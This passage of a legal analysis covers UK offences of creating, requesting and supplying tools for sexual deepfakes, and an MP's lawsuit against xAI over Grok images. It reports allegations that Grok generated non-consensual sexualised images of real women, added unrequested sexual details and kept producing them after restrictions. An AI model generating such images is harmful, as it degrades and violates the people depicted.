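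Parliament could remove the exception for altered images, or base the offence on whether the software removed clothing shown in the original photograph. Either change would cover the bikini pictures. A law based on lack of consent alone would also cover the pregnancy picture and a good deal of ordinary political caricature.

### Whether a prompt is creation or a request

In an answer in January 2025, Sackman called the creation offence "tech neutral" and said it would cover people using nudification apps. She was treating the person who uses the software as the maker. The same should apply to a chatbot, since typing an instruction into Grok is also a way of operating a program. A user who gets an intimate image from it has therefore probably created one.

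It is less clear that he has also requested one. Section 66F refers throughout to a request made to a "person or persons", and Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* describes the offence in the Bill as asking "another person" to make the image. Software is not a person in law. A prosecutor could argue that the request was made to xAI, since a company is a legal person, but no employee there reads the prompt. The prosecutor would have a better argument if the prompt was posted as a public reply on X rather than typed privately into the Grok app, because the section also covers a request that is available to people generally, and anyone can read a public reply.

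This matters most when the chatbot refuses, because then nobody has created an image. English law generally punishes attempts only at crimes that the Crown Court can try, and only magistrates' courts can try the two new offences (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). A man who privately asks a chatbot for a nude of his neighbour and is refused may therefore have committed neither offence, though he would be guilty if he sent the same request to a stranger who ignored him. Kendall told the Commons that it would be a crime to create "or seek to create" such content, but the Act may not cover private prompts that produce no image.

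### The pictures made before 6 February

Neither new offence applies to anything done before it came into force. The people who made the January images of Asato cannot face charges for creating or requesting them, even if the video meets the definition. Someone who makes a new version now could face charges. Asato's civil claim refers to section 66E, but that cannot make the January acts criminal.

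The sharing offence had been in force for two years by then, so anyone who posted the video could in principle be charged if it shows an intimate state. If Grok published the result in a public thread, prosecutors would have to show that the user who prompted it had made the image available to others. They would have a reasonable argument, because the definition of sharing covers making an image available "by any means". X would not count as the sharer merely because it provided the service.

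### Enforcement so far

Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the first conviction under the new law had come in June, without naming the man or the court. The man already had a conviction, and monitoring software on his phone had flagged that he was viewing explicit material involving people who looked underage. Investigators then found that he had been uploading pictures of women and a child to an AI platform to place them in sexual scenes. Few people who make deepfakes have monitoring software on their phones, so police are unlikely to find most others this way.

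Sharing an image leaves more for police to find, whereas a woman usually has nothing to report if the image stays on somebody's laptop. *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images of women* (2026), from the barristers' chambers 2KBW, describes one prosecution for sharing. Hampshire police learned of the website the man used in January 2024, when a woman reported doctored versions of her wedding photographs. He had posted more than 100 images of her there.

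Many of the pictures in the Grok cases were public. Even so, several police investigations have stalled because officers could not identify suspects, obtain information from X or pursue people overseas, according to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026). The requesting offence covers a man in England who asks a stranger abroad for a fake, but it has no equivalent rule for a man abroad who requests a fake of a woman in England. There are no known national figures for charges or convictions under either offence, and no known conviction for a request alone.

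## Acting against the makers of the tools

The creation and requesting offences apply to the person who wants the image. A company does not commit either offence merely by offering a nudification app. Prosecutors could accuse it of assisting its users' crimes under the Serious Crime Act 2007, but they would have to prove that it believed those crimes would happen. The company could answer that it meant the app for pictures of consenting adults. Convicting one user also leaves the app online for others to use. According to SWGfL, the Commons Women and Equalities Committee found in March 2025 that there was "no legitimate reason whatsoever" for anyone to use such apps or for them to exist.

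The government promised a ban on the tools in its December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls. Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had reviewed online pornography for the government, proposed one in the Lords committee on the Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers tabled their own clause on 23 February 2026. Hanson and Levitt explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that it would target those who design, supply and profit from the tools, not the people who use them. The clause became Lords amendment 255, and the Commons accepted it. The Bill became law on 29 April, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), and the new offence came into force on 29 June.

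### The nudification-tool offence

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a website that undresses people in photographs on its own servers as well as an app that users download.

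Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier had made or supplied the tool for creating fake nudes. They need not show that the supplier wanted anyone to create one, or that anyone did. A disclaimer would therefore be little help to the supplier of an app advertised as able to undress women. Whether the people in the pictures consent does not matter at this stage, so the supplier cannot rely on the excuse that the app was only for consenting adults. The supplier does have a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool on anyone without their consent.

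The maximum sentence is three years in prison, six times the maximum for creating an image. A director who consented to the company's offence, or connived at it, is also guilty. Police, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom have their own defences. A service that stores a tool for somebody else is not liable if it did not know what the tool was and removed it promptly on finding out. That rule would probably protect an app store, one of Asato's targets, until somebody told it what the tool was.

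The offence has two important limits. It uses the same definition of an intimate image as the creation offence, so an app that only put women into ordinary bikinis would probably be legal. It also covers conduct abroad mainly when the supplier is a British national or company. To prosecute a foreign company, prosecutors would have to argue that supplying customers in England counts as supplying the tool there, and then find somebody to put on trial.

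### Whether the offence covers chatbots

Nothing in section 66I exempts a general-purpose chatbot, and Hanson and Levitt included AI models and bots among the things it would cover. But a chatbot also writes letters and computer code, so a reasonable person might well not think that its developer supplied it for making fake nudes. That view could change if the developer promoted a sexual mode, or kept offering image editing after learning that users were undressing women with it. The defence of reasonable steps seems most useful to developers of general-purpose chatbots, since the developer of an app built to undress people could hardly rely on it. No court is known to have ruled on whether section 66I covers these chatbots.

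Ministers relied on a separate measure, rather than the offence, to cover Grok. In the Commons debate of 14 April (Westminster Brief, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, presented amendment 255 as the measure against nudification tools and amendment 367 as the measure for general-purpose chatbots "such as Grok". Amendment 367 lets the Technology Secretary make regulations bringing unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Their providers would then have to remove illegal images proactively or face action by Ofcom. Jones said the two measures together would "deliver an effective ban on nudification tools". Levitt made the same argument in the Lords two days later, though she gave the chatbot amendment's number as 395.

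That was the government's answer to critics who thought the offence too narrow. On 12 March, the End Violence Against Women Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, had called it "extremely limited and essentially unworkable". EVAW (2026) gave no reasons, but the most likely weaknesses are the doubt about tools with many uses and the difficulty of reaching foreign suppliers. "Unworkable" seems too strong when a British company sells an app openly designed to undress people in images, because the reasonable-person test should be easy to meet.

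Amendment 367 addresses the doubt about chatbots only if ministers use the power. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes it as a power to make regulations, and no regulations under it are known. PoliticsHome's *Labour MP Wants Tech-Facilitated Violence Against Women Defined In Law* (2026) reports that the government has already extended the duties to chatbots, though this may refer to the power itself. EVAW noted that this is a "Henry VIII" clause, which lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without passing another one. Ministers preferred this power to Baroness Kidron's proposed chatbot amendments, which one MP described as a way to stop harmful AI products reaching the market.

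Because supplying the tools is now a crime, social media companies must take down posts that offer them, and search engines must make links to them harder to find. These duties may do more than prosecution to limit foreign suppliers, since a developer overseas could lose most of its British customers even if British police never reach it.

### The rejected possession offence

Bertin also wanted to punish people who possess software that can produce nude images of somebody else. The Lords voted for her amendment 505 against the government's wishes. Ministers asked the Commons to reject it, arguing that the other measures were enough and that many users never possess a nudification tool. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Levitt explained that people usually access the tools online, so they do not possess them "in the technical legal sense". The Act contains no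 possession offence.

Levitt was right about websites and chatbots, but people who download an image model and run it on their own computer do possess it. No company handles their requests, so none can refuse them. If they alter a general model to produce nudes, they may be guilty of adapting a generator. Someone who downloads a finished tool commits no offence until they make an image or try to pass the tool on. Asato assumed a ban on both possession and sale when she compared the tools with zombie knives, but Parliament has banned only the supply of the tools.

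### What changed for the creation offence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* did not change what prosecutors must prove about a person who creates a deepfake, or the time limit for charging them. The creation and requesting offences already had a longer limit of up to three years, which Schedule 13 to the Act extends to other crimes, including the basic sharing offence. Without the extension, prosecutors can have more time to charge someone with creating an image than with sharing it. The published text of the Act still marks the extension as not in force.

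The most useful change for victims of the creation offence is the image deletion order. Owen had kept asking about online copies, and told Levitt in committee that images in the cloud were "the real problem", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 20 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26*. The order covers data that an offender stores by any means, or that someone else stores for him, and requires irreversible deletion. A court can also order him to delete other intimate images of the same woman. Breaking the order carries up to five years in prison, ten times the maximum for creating the image.

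Judges still do not have to make the order, but they must give reasons if they refuse. This should help with Owen's complaint that courts seldom took images away from offenders. The published text gives no start date for the deletion power, and courts will not be able to use it for offences committed before it begins. If a man made a deepfake in the summer of 2026, a court can take his laptop but cannot make one of the new orders against him.

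To carry out the promise Kendall made in January, the government also tabled amendments in February to make creating and requesting sexually explicit deepfakes priority offences.

Since 29 June, platforms and search engines have also had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or somebody acting for them. They must look for copies too. A company that defies an Ofcom decision about this duty commits a crime, and its senior executives may be personally liable. But the duty covers only images whose sharing is a crime, and the platform is the first to judge whether an image is intimate.

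Owen secured several other changes, usually in a weaker form than she had proposed. Peers voted for her register of hashes, which are codes that let platforms recognise a known image and block it. Ministers agreed to give legal backing to a register, probably run by the Revenge Porn Helpline, but left the duties on companies to later regulations. They accepted an offence of sharing, but not making, images defaced with semen, a kind of picture she had tried to cover in 2024. They also agreed to criminalise copying an intimate picture shared only for temporary viewing. Owen proposed another amendment to make smaller platforms more transparent about how fast they remove images, but withdrew it after Levitt promised that Ofcom would be able to demand the figures.

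### The clauses Asato tabled

Asato's own amendments to the Bill were about pornography. She spoke to four new clauses on 18 June 2025, all based on Bertin's review, and none of them concerned the creation of deepfakes. Her speech, in Parallel Parliament, sets out what each would have done:

- New clause 102 would have banned pornography showing any strangulation. The existing law applied only where the act clearly threatened life.
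- New clause 103 dealt with sexual content that presents performers as children or as members of the same family, and would have applied the offline rules to it online.
- New clause 104 would have extended the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to pornography sites that publish only commercial material.
- New clause 105 would have made sites check the age and consent of every performer, and let performers withdraw consent after publication.

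The Act includes most of this in some form. Jones credited Asato by name when she presented the strangulation ban to the Commons. The Act also bans some pornography in which adults play children or step-relatives. On performers' consent, ministers accepted only a duty to report to Parliament within a year and a power to make rules afterwards.

The April 2026 debate covered the nudification-tool offence, for which Asato had campaigned since 2024. She barely touched on it in her speech, mentioning non-consensual intimate images only once, in an opening list of things the Bill would tackle. Most of the speech was about pornography, and much of the rest was about the legal definition of honour-based abuse. She did not mention the creation offence or amendment 505. She deserves credit for pressing for a ban on the tools, but there is no sign that she wrote or amended the clause that introduced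 it.

### The claim against xAI

The Online Safety Act gives victims no right to sue a company that breaks it. Asato has had to rely on older law in her High Court claim, which she announced on 3 June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *British Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images* (2026). Her two main grounds are misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. According to JURIST's summary of her detailed pleading, the alleged breaches include processing her data unfairly and without a legal basis, ignoring her right to object, and failing to build data protection into Grok's design.

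The privacy ground is open to question because the images disclose no real fact about Asato's body. Her solicitor, Lucie Audibert, told Computer Weekly that the argument would probably depend on whether a deepfake is an image of the victim in which she has an expectation of privacy. Audibert argues that a picture made to look exactly like someone, in order to degrade her, misuses her private information. For the data protection claim, Asato has to show that xAI was a "controller", meaning that it decided why and how Grok used her data. If the users alone decided this, the company would have far fewer duties towards her.

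Most of the allegations about Grok's design concern that second issue. Her lawyers say that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, included "no restrictions on adult sexual content" and an instruction to "assume good intent". They also allege that xAI weakened earlier safety filters, and that in January it put a "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription instead of removing it. These allegations, and the claim that Grok added sexual details nobody had requested, are about what the company built and do not depend on identifying any user. Audibert admitted that her team knows very little about how Grok works internally, so the documents xAI has to disclose could matter a great deal.

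Asato's pleading also cites section 66E, but the creation offence took effect after the January images were made and does not itself give victims a right to compensation. It is more relevant to the orders she wants the court to make for the future, since anyone who now used Grok to make an intimate image of her would probably be committing a crime.

She is asking for damages, a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, and an order under the Data Protection Act 2018. The order would make the company delete every copy of the images, stop training on her data and install "effective and permanent technical measures" to prevent Grok from producing manipulated images of her. She has some reason to ask for more than a promise, because Reuters found in early February that Grok was still making sexualised pictures after the new restrictions, even when users said the people shown had not consented.

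The company, now called SpaceXSI, denies liability in a defence dated 29 October. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company says it removed the images that broke its rules, including the chloroform video. It argues that sensible viewers would recognise the remaining pictures as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it says it did not determine what users typed. It also disputes her right to the order.

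The argument about implausibility is serious in privacy law, and it may succeed for an image like the one of Asato pregnant with quintuplets. It would not help someone accused of the creation offence, which depends on whether an image looks like a photograph, not whether it fools anybody. The argument about users' prompts is weaker, at least if Grok did add details of its own. Asato replied on 19 November that the company "wants to have it both ways". She says it admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests, gathered images from the internet and published the results from its own account, yet presents itself as a bystander. No trial date or ruling is known.

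### What else Asato wants

Asato told PoliticsHome that she had "nowhere else" to go after X decided that the images she reported did not break its rules. Ofcom cannot investigate individual complaints. She wants ministers to reconsider creating an independent advocacy body that could take up such cases and collect evidence of breaches across several platforms. Peers unsuccessfully proposed a version for children during the passage of the Online Safety Bill. Asato argues that a regulator that never examines individual cases cannot see the total harm they cause. Her lawyers' experience supports the case for an intermediary. Audibert said that X often removes images only after several rounds of legal letters, which few victims can afford.

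She also wants Ofcom's guidance on violence against women and girls to become compulsory. She called it very comprehensive but said "nobody's following it", partly because companies face no penalty for ignoring it. This would probably be the simplest of her proposals to enact, since the guidance already exists.

Her call for a statutory definition of technology-facilitated violence against women and girls is harder to assess, because she has not published any wording and a definition would not create a crime or a duty on its own. Her speech on honour-based abuse suggests that she wants one because she expects police and other services to act on what is explicitly named in law. A government spokesperson did not commit to any of her proposals, and responded by citing the 48-hour rule and the liability of senior managers.

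On the June podcast Asato had praised Denmark's plan for rights over one's own likeness. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that copyright protects original works and a face is not one, so these rights are not strictly copyright, though people often call them that. Such a right would appeal to Asato because it need not depend on nudity, so it could cover the bikini pictures that the creation offence probably misses. The drawback is that it treats a person's image partly as property. Verfassungsblog (2026) warns that the Danish rights may be transferable and open to commercial use, and that victims of deepfake pornography will still need traditional personality rights, which nobody can sell.

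It also warns that national laws alone will not be enough, because deepfakes cross borders so easily. On the podcast, Asato similarly asked for British law to cover tools used abroad against people in the UK. The nudification-tool offence applies to British suppliers overseas but does not clearly cover a foreign company whose foreign customer makes a deepfake of a woman in Lowestoft. Parliament could extend the offence to any tool used against somebody in Britain, but police would still need another country's help to arrest a supplier abroad.
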